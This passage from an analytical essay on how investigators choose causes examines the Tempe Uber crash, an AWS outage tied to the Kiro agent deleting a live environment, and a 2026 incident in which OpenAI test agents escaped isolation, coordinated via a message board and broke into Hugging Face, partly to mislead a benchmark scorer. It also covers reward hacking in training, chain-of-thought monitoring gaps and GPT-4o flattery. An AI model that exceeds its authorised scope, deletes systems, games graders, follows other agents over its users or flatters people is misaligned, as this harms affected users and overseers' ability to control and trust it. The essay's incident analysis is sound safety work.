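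The NTSB in effect stopped at one point in the causal chain when it named a probable cause and at another when it made recommendations. It gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but none of its six recommendations was about her. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. NHTSA does not appear among the contributing factors. The recommendations are a better guide than the probable cause to what the investigators thought would prevent the next crash.

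### Whether different analysts find the same causes

If a cause partly reflects where the analyst stopped, two competent analysts could study the same accident and report different causes. Olsen and Shorrock tested this in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF Safety Classification System* (2010). The Australian Defence Force was using a version of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a set of categories derived from Reason's model, to code the factors behind incidents. In three field studies at one air traffic control unit, the researchers had many people code the same two incident reports, compared one person's coding of a large set of reports with the original analysts' codes, and had four people code the same material again months later. Agreement was low in all three studies, for both broad and fine categories, including between the four coders' own earlier and later codes.

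These people were sorting factors from written reports. Investigators who begin with wreckage, logs and witnesses make more choices and so have more room to differ, although they can also gather more evidence when they disagree. The result comes from one adapted scheme in one setting, so applying its figures elsewhere would be rash.

AcciMap may be more prone to the problem because it has no built-in list of categories. Stanton and colleagues note that this makes it flexible but raises concerns about whether different analysts would reach the same results, and that researchers have since built category schemes for AcciMaps of lorry crashes and outdoor-activity accidents. Analysts who agree perfectly could still be wrong, because a shared set of categories can lead them all to the same mistake.

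### Why investigators separate cause from blame

Aviation has the most developed rules on this. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN aviation agency ICAO maintains, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Under the annex, identifying a cause does not imply fault. The annex defines a contributing factor loosely, as something whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident or the severity of its consequences. Arizona's weak oversight could plausibly meet that standard without passing the but-for test that a why-because graph requires.

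Annex 13 does not apply to road crashes, but the NTSB follows the same principle and does not assign fault. Its regulations describe investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties". One reason for keeping fault out of the investigation is that investigators depend on companies and individuals for data and testimony, and people who expect a lawsuit have a motive to withhold information. Uber gave the NTSB its sensor data, took part in the inquiry as a formal party and simulated the crash on request.

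An investigator looking for ways to prevent the next crash can list a factor on moderate evidence, because fixing something that turns out not to have mattered usually does little harm. But a court that orders someone to pay damages needs proof to a legal standard, and the person accused needs a chance to contest it. US law therefore bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages over a matter mentioned in it. Otherwise a jury might treat the probable cause as an official verdict, and every party to an investigation would have reason to fight over its wording. Litigants may still use investigators' factual reports, which NTSB regulations treat separately.

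The statute covers suits for damages but not criminal cases. Green recounts in *Death By Uber 1* that prosecutors charged the operator while Uber escaped all liability.

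## An Amazon cloud outage: choosing which cause to name

A company usually has a commercial interest in how it explains its own outage, unlike the NTSB when it explained the Tempe crash. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells to customers. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. The two sides dispute few of the events and disagree mostly about which cause to name.

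### What the two sides accept

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, went down for 13 hours in a region in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the service ran. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. It normally required a second person to approve such a change, but these engineers did not need that approval.

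In a reply published on 20 February, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls". It had already told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon therefore accepts that the outage happened, that an AI tool was involved and that the permissions were too broad. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers depend on.

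TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Its reply does not mention what Kiro did, and it calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration. The claims about the deletion and the 13 hours therefore rest on anonymous sources. Both claims are probably true, since Amazon was publicly correcting the newspaper and had good reason to deny them if they were false. But the lack of a denial is much weaker evidence than a log would be.

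Nobody outside Amazon seems to know whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user changes the settings. So either somebody had changed the settings, the engineer approved the deletion, or the safeguard failed. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which best fits the first explanation.

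The two sides do disagree about a second incident, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon. An outsider could settle that question by finding out which system failed, but the dispute over the December outage is harder to settle that way.

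### Removing one factor at a time

People have named three causes of the December outage: the agent's action, the broad permissions and the missing review. Applying the but-for test to each means asking whether the outage would have happened without it.

| Factor removed | Would the outage still have happened? | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's deletion of the environment | Probably not | The deletion took place as reported, and nobody was about to do the same by hand |
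| The overly broad permissions | Probably not | The permissions Amazon expected the engineer to have would have blocked the deletion |
| The missing second approval | Perhaps not | A reviewer would have seen the danger and refused |

The answer about review is the least certain, because a reviewer in a hurry might have approved the plan. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. This suggests that people skip checks they think are needed, but the survey covered developers checking code they were about to submit and did not measure how often a second person would stop a deletion.

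If all three assumptions hold, the outage depended on every one of these factors. Let K be 1 if Kiro issues the deletion, P be 1 if the permissions allow it, and R be 1 if nobody has to review it. The outage O then follows a simple equation:

O = K × P × R

All three factors were 1 in December, so O was 1. Changing any of them to 0 makes O equal 0, meaning that the outage needed all three at once. As at Tempe, there was no known backup cause. The equation has no term for which factor mattered most, and it would be a mistake to divide the outage into shares, such as 70 per cent for the permissions and 30 per cent for the agent.

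Amazon made two claims when it called the cause "user error … not AI". The first, that access controls caused the outage, is plausible, and the outside engineers and analysts TechTarget interviewed largely agreed that the weakness was in access and review. The second, that AI did not cause it, doesn't follow from the first. To support it, Amazon would have to show that the outage would have happened without Kiro's action, or that Kiro did nothing that led to it.

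On a more charitable reading, Amazon may have meant that the software had no defect, and that an agent with permission to delete an environment did something it was allowed to do. That is a claim about the kind of failure, and even if it is true, the deletion could still be an actual cause of the outage. Whether it is true depends on what task the engineer gave Kiro and whether deleting the environment was a sensible way to do it, and Amazon has not published information on either.

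### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon also argued that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action", which is almost certainly correct. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same error, but replies that a person didn't.

The reply is right about this particular outage. A but-for test depends on what would have happened without Kiro's action, and Amazon only says what could have happened. Even if an engineer had been about to delete the same environment by hand, which nobody has reported, Kiro's action would still be an actual cause, as the agent's command was in the customer-table case.

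Amazon's argument does help in deciding what to fix. If most engineers given Kiro's task, with the same permissions and no reviewer, would also have deleted the environment, then replacing the agent with a person would have achieved little, and the sensible fix would be to narrow the permissions. If hardly any would have, something about the agent's choice needs explaining. Narrower permissions would protect the service in both cases, which is a good reason to start there. But the two cases would have very different implications for another company deciding how much freedom to give Kiro.

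"Coincidence" could also be a claim about rates. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs) reports that the company wants 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. When most developers use such tools, AI will be involved in many outages even if it makes outages no more common. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing outages per change with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty, and a couple of incidents are far too few. Even a favourable result would only be about general causation and would not establish what caused the December outage.

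The Decoder makes a weaker objection, that adding safeguards after the incident fits poorly with the explanation of user error. A second reviewer can catch a person's mistakes as well as an agent's, so the safeguards are consistent with either explanation. They are better evidence that Amazon thought the missing review mattered, although Amazon named only access controls in its headline explanation.

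### Why people pick one cause

The lawyers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied this kind of choice in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They noticed that people seldom call every necessary condition a cause. A house fire needs oxygen, but people name the dropped cigarette because oxygen is normally there. If a factory keeps oxygen out of a manufacturing process and a leak lets it in, people would name the leak as the cause of a fire. What counts as abnormal also depends on who is asking. In one of their examples, a farmer attributes a famine to drought, while an international food authority attributes it to the government's failure to build up reserves.

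They also thought that people favour free and deliberate human acts as causes. Suppose one person carelessly starts a small fire and another deliberately pours petrol on it as it dies down. Most people would say the second person caused the blaze, and would not trace it back any further.

Neither principle picks a single cause of the AWS outage. The permissions were broader than Amazon expected, the lack of review departed from normal practice, and deleting a live environment to solve a problem is presumably unusual, so abnormality doesn't single out one of the three. As for deliberate acts, much of the coverage says that Kiro "decided" to delete the environment. If an agent's decision is enough like a person's, tracing can stop there. If Kiro is only a tool, the search moves back to the engineer, who may not have known that a deletion was coming and so may not have deliberately caused the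 outage. Hart and Honoré wrote about people and natural events, and an AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either group.

Germund Hesslow, a Swedish philosopher and neuroscientist, gave a more general account in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988). Other writers had proposed criteria such as whether a condition was unusual, whether someone was responsible for it and whether someone could change it. Hesslow argued that an explanation usually compares the case with others in which the effect did not occur. The selected cause is whatever makes the difference between them, so conditions common to all the cases are excluded.

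The AWS dispute looks much less confusing on this account, because the proposed causes answer different questions and so don't compete. Kiro's deletion of Cost Explorer's environment explains why the service failed that day and not the day before, assuming that the permissions had been too broad on both days. The permissions could well explain why this use of Kiro led to an outage when others didn't. The missing review explains why this change went through when a similar one elsewhere in AWS would have stopped for approval.

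Once somebody chooses a comparison, the facts still limit which answers are correct. If the engineer's colleagues all had equally broad permissions and used Kiro every day without trouble, the permissions would no longer explain why this use went wrong, though they would still pass the but-for test.

People often choose a comparison based on what they can correct. Amazon's managers can change permissions and review rules, and the team that builds Kiro can block it from deleting live environments. A customer thinking of buying Kiro can't change Amazon's internal permissions, and would learn more from how the agent behaves when its permissions are too broad. Amazon's answer, even if accurate, may therefore be the most useful one for its managers but the wrong one for its customers.

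### How people judge an AI in a causal chain

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people make such choices when one candidate is an AI. They recruited British and American participants online, 50 for the first experiment and about 160 for each of the other four. Each participant read a short story in which an AI system hacks into hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

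In the first experiment, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose on its own to hack. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and Brown a rating of 42. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. In the third, the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking.

| Story | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
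| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 83 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 92 | 25 |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as more of a cause, whichever role the human had. When one party set a harmless goal and the other chose a criminal way to reach it, participants rated whoever chose the method as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as a mechanism that passes on the human's influence, but see an AI choosing its own methods as closer to an independent agent. Giving the AI control of the goal as well as the method made no significant difference.

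The story in which Brown orders the hacking separates selection from dependence unusually clearly. Participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without Brown (an average rating of 24) as without the AI (22), yet they rated Brown 20 points higher as a cause. They apparently treated both contributions as necessary and then favored one as the cause, much as Amazon and its critics did.

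Adding another party also changed the ratings. In the fourth experiment, participants read about a developer who had either ignored worrying safety test results or skipped the tests. They rated the developer as highly causal and Brown as less so, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. The fifth experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, participants rated the tool at 78, the model at 69 and Brown at 25. He played the same part in the matching story with an undivided AI, where participants rated him at 51.

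That drop is hard to explain as a discovery about causation, since describing the AI in more detail does not make Brown's request any less necessary. It may partly reflect a difference between samples, because Carro and Lagnado compared participants recruited for separate experiments, and those in the fifth were about eight years older on average than those in the second. The wording of the stories may also have affected the ratings. In one story, the AI "took the initiative" and acted "autonomously", which strongly encourages readers to treat it as an agent.

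Ratings like these can help predict what jurors, journalists and customers will say about an incident. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense, so the predictions could matter in court. The ratings cannot establish what caused a real outage, because the participants received the facts of an invented story and had nothing to investigate. If an outage would have happened without Kiro, it did not depend on Kiro, even if most participants said it did. The findings may not apply to ordinary software failures, because every story was about a serious crime.

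Still, the results suggest why both sides describe the AWS outage as they do. An agent that "decided" to delete an environment resembles the AI that chose hacking by itself, and readers will tend to name it as the cause. Comparing Kiro to "any developer tool" makes it sound more like the AI that followed orders, which directs attention to the person using it. "User error" also leaves out the developer, whom participants judged harshly. Here, Amazon was both the developer and the user's employer.

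### The interests of whoever names the cause

GeekWire observes that stories about outages caused by AI are especially unwelcome to Amazon because it sells these tools to AWS customers. The company has also planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. It would benefit more from a finding that an employee had the wrong permissions than from a finding that its product was at fault. The newspaper and its sources may have had motives as well. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's engineers had been under pressure to use Kiro although many preferred rival tools, and a report that AI caused an outage attracts readers.

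A company's interests can affect how it describes the size of an outage as well as its cause. AWS told The Decoder that the interruption had affected one of its two regions in mainland China. In its public reply, AWS said the interruption had affected one of its 39 regions worldwide. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the outage sound much smaller.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping site, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back months. Somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, but they don't show why the phrase was deleted. An editor could have removed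 it to protect the company's AI strategy, or because the evidence did not support it.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that the company's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. So by Amazon's own account, the AI's advice was one of the steps that led to the incident.

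Amazon might have a better case here than it had in December. Without the AI tool, the engineer might have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake, and then the incident would not have depended on the tool. But Amazon did not say this, and an engineer reading the page directly might have noticed how old it was. Which cause to name also depends on the outcome being explained. Bad advice could explain why the mistake happened, and weak containment explains why it affected so many customers. Amazon's statement presents weak containment as if it were the only cause.

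A company's repairs can show what it thinks went wrong, as the NTSB's recommendations did for Tempe. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that after the March outages Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews for each change. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the reviews apply to everyone. As in December, Amazon responded partly by having another person check changes before they reached the live system. This is good evidence that it considered unchecked changes a problem, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to the outages. For the December outage, it would help to know which commands Kiro ran, what the engineer approved and which permissions were in force. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but does not appear to have published it.

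## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: what logs and transcripts show

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was testing how well they could hack. Investigators had more records than they could read, whereas outsiders who argued about the Kiro outage had no record of what the agent did. The records of the breach included server logs, code on several machines, and transcripts (stored records of the agents' inputs, tool calls and outputs). The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Investigators soon agreed on most of what the agents had done, but the published explanation of why they did it changed within about five weeks.

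### The attack in brief

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task requires an agent to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another, but both forms of isolation failed. On 8 July some agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store, and from 11 to 13 July hundreds of agents worked together against Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

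The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

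### How the explanation changed

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while following up an alert on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI's technical report describes how these matches linked the two investigations. The matches are strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved, and finding them did not require interpreting an agent's reasoning.

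In a statement the following day, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions" and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The press repeated this motive. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, for example, said the models had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that others in the industry wanted more detail, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report.

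OpenAI also revised its description of the main model. Its first statement described a "pre-release" model, but in an update on 28 July the company said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By then OpenAI had encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it, which later limited what anybody could test.

Both reports came out on 26 August. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI gave both motives that day without choosing between them. Its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), names agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. But it also reports that most agents already had the correct flag, and that many went on attacking days later because of what they thought the scorer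 would check. The longer technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

### What each kind of record can support

Server logs are the best evidence that an action ran. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators can use such entries to follow an attack from one machine to the next, which supports claims about involvement and a chain of influence, but the entries don't show what the agents hoped to gain.

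Recovered code is evidence of what someone was trying to do, but not that it worked. In the shared software store, OpenAI found a program that agents had put there under a trusted name to try to get one of the test's target machines to load it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had run the program. On 13 July agents also changed a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged or released it. To show that such code had an effect, investigators need a record from the machine it was meant to affect. If the logs have gaps, failing to find that record is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

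Messages between agents are even weaker evidence. One agent thought it had found a pattern in when the agents' machines restarted, and told others to prepare for the next restart. METR found that the prediction was wrong, so an investigator who relied on the message would have recorded a restart schedule that did not exist.

A transcript combines a log-like record of tool calls and outputs with reasoning text that the model produced. METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied, apparently as tests, and it could not rule out changes that were harder to spot.

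Comparing several kinds of record can correct a causal claim that sounds obvious. OpenAI's first statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity. But METR's timeline shows that a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked, so the lockout did end their access, but it came too late to have ended most of the activity. METR does not know why the earlier agents stopped, but because so many stopped together, it suspects that some outside process shut them down.

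### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

One reason to accept METR's account of the motive is that the agents already had a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. One agent suggested the method within an hour of the message board's first message, and another later confirmed that it worked. An agent that only wanted the answer could have used the method, submitted the flag and stopped.

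Some agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they could not pass honestly. They began looking for ways to mislead the scorer and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had. A server log could not have revealed this part of the explanation, because the agents' belief in the check appeared only in what they had read and written.

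To find out how common this motive was, METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. It had GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and tag the reasons each agent expressed. An agent could have more than one tag.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
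| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts, in a private dataset | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers weaken the July account less than METR's headline conclusion suggests. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two tags. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR adds that the two were often hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other attempts as clues about the scorer. METR also did not have time to check the tags carefully.

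The sample of agents that joined in the busiest hour can help explain why the attack grew, but not how it began. The idea of looking for Hugging Face credentials seems to have come from the agent that started the message board. On 9 July, that agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark and asked whether anyone could access it. Its interest in the dataset is closer to the motive OpenAI described in July.

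Curiosity about the scorer does not explain the timing either, because agents had been trying to understand the scorer since the board's first day. About 20 per cent of those on the board were taking part in the attack until another agent demonstrated a way to read Hugging Face's files. Participation then rose above 90 per cent within hours. On Hesslow's view of cause selection, the demonstration better explains why participation rose that morning, while interest in the scorer better explains why the agents attacked at all.

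### What METR could and could not examine

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, agreed on seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where indicated in the report. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so many of the published "thoughts" are paraphrases.

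METR tested whether its records were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR and OpenAI then took random messages from the board, searched for the agents that had written them, and found that this set covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR repeated the test with 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a particular agent. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent because many had gaps or ended early.

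Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The analyst model missed a large amount of data for an early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to accept the framing of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the agent had given the change a misleadingly innocent label. This bias matters especially for the table of motives, because the analyst model will tend to record an agent's stated reason as the real one. METR caught no deliberate deception by the analyst model but was not confident that it would have noticed.

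The data also had no comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's analysis covered only those that used the message board. The analysis can show what those agents had in common, but not how they differed from the rest.

Before the attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents with more reasoning effort were also more likely to take part. OpenAI set both the tasks and the effort, so this evidence is closer to an experiment than most of the evidence about the attack. It supports the claim that hard tasks and long runs led agents to the board, although part of the effect of long runs may be that they gave agents more time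 to find it.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the share of tasks that no model had solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer accepted flags that agents had obtained by other means.

### Why written reasoning is evidence of a motive but not proof

There are good reasons to take the chains of thought seriously. The agents wrote them before acting, and their later actions largely matched what they had written. Agents that described the flag as insufficient spent days on the scorer rather than simply submitting it. They also wrote openly about breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched the transcripts for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning text to fool the scorer and found none, and the agents seemed to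 assume that the scorer would not read that text. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which makes the models less likely to learn to write reasoning that looks good.

A model's chain of thought can leave out what its behaviour actually depended on. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has omitted a cause. Models have often failed such tests. These failures mostly involve short questions, so they can't be used to estimate how much the agents left out over several days of hacking, but they show that the agents' written reasoning can't be assumed to be complete.

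What the agents wrote during this attack might have omitted the influence of a habit from training. If training had made a model inclined to probe its surroundings, it might have done so whatever reason it wrote down. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that earlier agents' records might contain "novel exploration" and that it had a large budget and could help others. This could be a sincere but vague plan or a justification for something the model would have done anyway.

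Pressure from other agents is easier to see. In an example from OpenAI, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. The order of events supports the reasoning text, since the agent's behaviour changed just after the message arrived. But this is a single case, and nobody knows whether the agent would have gone ahead without the message.

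An intervention would give better evidence. Researchers could tell half of a new group of agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether fewer of them attacked an outside system, ideally in a simulation. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. Finding no drop in attacks might still be hard to interpret, because most of the agents in METR's sample expressed an interest both in the scorer and in solutions or records. If either interest was enough to make an agent join, the attack was overdetermined, like the loss of the customer table.

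METR's explanation is still the better one, mainly because it can account for agents that kept going after they had the answer. That argument is based on what the agents did as well as what they wrote. The 60 per cent figure is much less certain.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

The agents' motives do not explain why these models were willing to act on them. OpenAI attributes this partly to training, and some of its evidence is direct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the interface had no such function. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and again received a reward.

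OpenAI also used automated monitors to search the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the main model. Over the part of the run that OpenAI published, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, became much more common.

OpenAI observed the rewards and measured the trends, but it inferred that the rewards helped cause the attack in July. The inference is plausible, because rewarding a behaviour is supposed to make it more common. But probing could also have increased because the model was becoming more capable, or because more of the later tasks were broken. After the attack, OpenAI tuned its monitors to detect this sort of behaviour better, but that doesn't help explain why the behaviour occurred. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also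 joined the attack, so the main model's training cannot be the whole explanation unless the two models shared the relevant parts of it. OpenAI's summary says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". Retraining the model without the rewarded episodes, a form of ablation, would test the inference more directly.

The claim about OpenAI's production set-up comes from an experiment. After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). Elsewhere in the technical report, OpenAI describes a similar drop in "preliminary experiments" with the prompt and harness of Codex, its coding product. It does not give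 the number of runs or name the model it tested, which may not have been the one behind most of the attack. Because OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, the experiment also cannot separate their effects.

Even if the figure is right for a single agent, the risk of another such incident might fall by much less. The agents could coordinate once one of them had started a message board that others could find. Suppose that 10,000 agents run independently and each has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a board. It is then practically certain that one will. If a better set-up cuts each agent's chance to 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one board is

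1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a better set-up would presumably also make agents less likely to join a board once they found it. But a rate measured on separate agents is a poor guide to what thousands of them will do together.

OpenAI's claim about early warnings is partly documented. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through the software store, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the store offline. The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they should have.

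Whether an earlier response would have prevented the attack depends on the response. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked one route that the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which erased the message board. This remedy failed, as agents had a new board on 8 July, the day after OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. Keeping ExploitGym switched off would almost certainly have prevented the attack, since all or nearly all of the agents involved were working on its tasks.

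OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI can check whether and when the system raises an alarm by running it on old transcripts, but this doesn't establish how staff would have responded. In June, they received an alarm and let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

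### What a root-cause investigation would need

In late July, before its work at OpenAI began, METR set out what it thought such an investigation should involve. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. It also listed the access they would need, but did not get most of that access itself in August.

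| What METR proposed | What it had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 July or later |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
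| Ablations of the training data, for the most thorough investigations | None, for the same reason |

Outsiders would need most of the missing items to test OpenAI's explanation of its training, so they have to take that explanation largely on trust. At Tempe, Uber also supplied much of the data, but the NTSB decided which questions to ask and what to publish. METR worked at OpenAI's invitation, and acknowledges that while drafting and editing, its team considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

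## Faults in Grok and GPT-4o: testing a cause by changing the system

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not run the model behind most of the attack, so they could not change one thing and see whether the agents behaved differently. A developer whose own chatbot starts misbehaving can usually make this kind of deliberate change, called an intervention. OpenAI did so in 2025 when ChatGPT began flattering its users, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did so the same year when its chatbot Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X. How much an intervention can establish depends on what the developer changed and what it measured afterwards.

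### Rolling back GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began moving all users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

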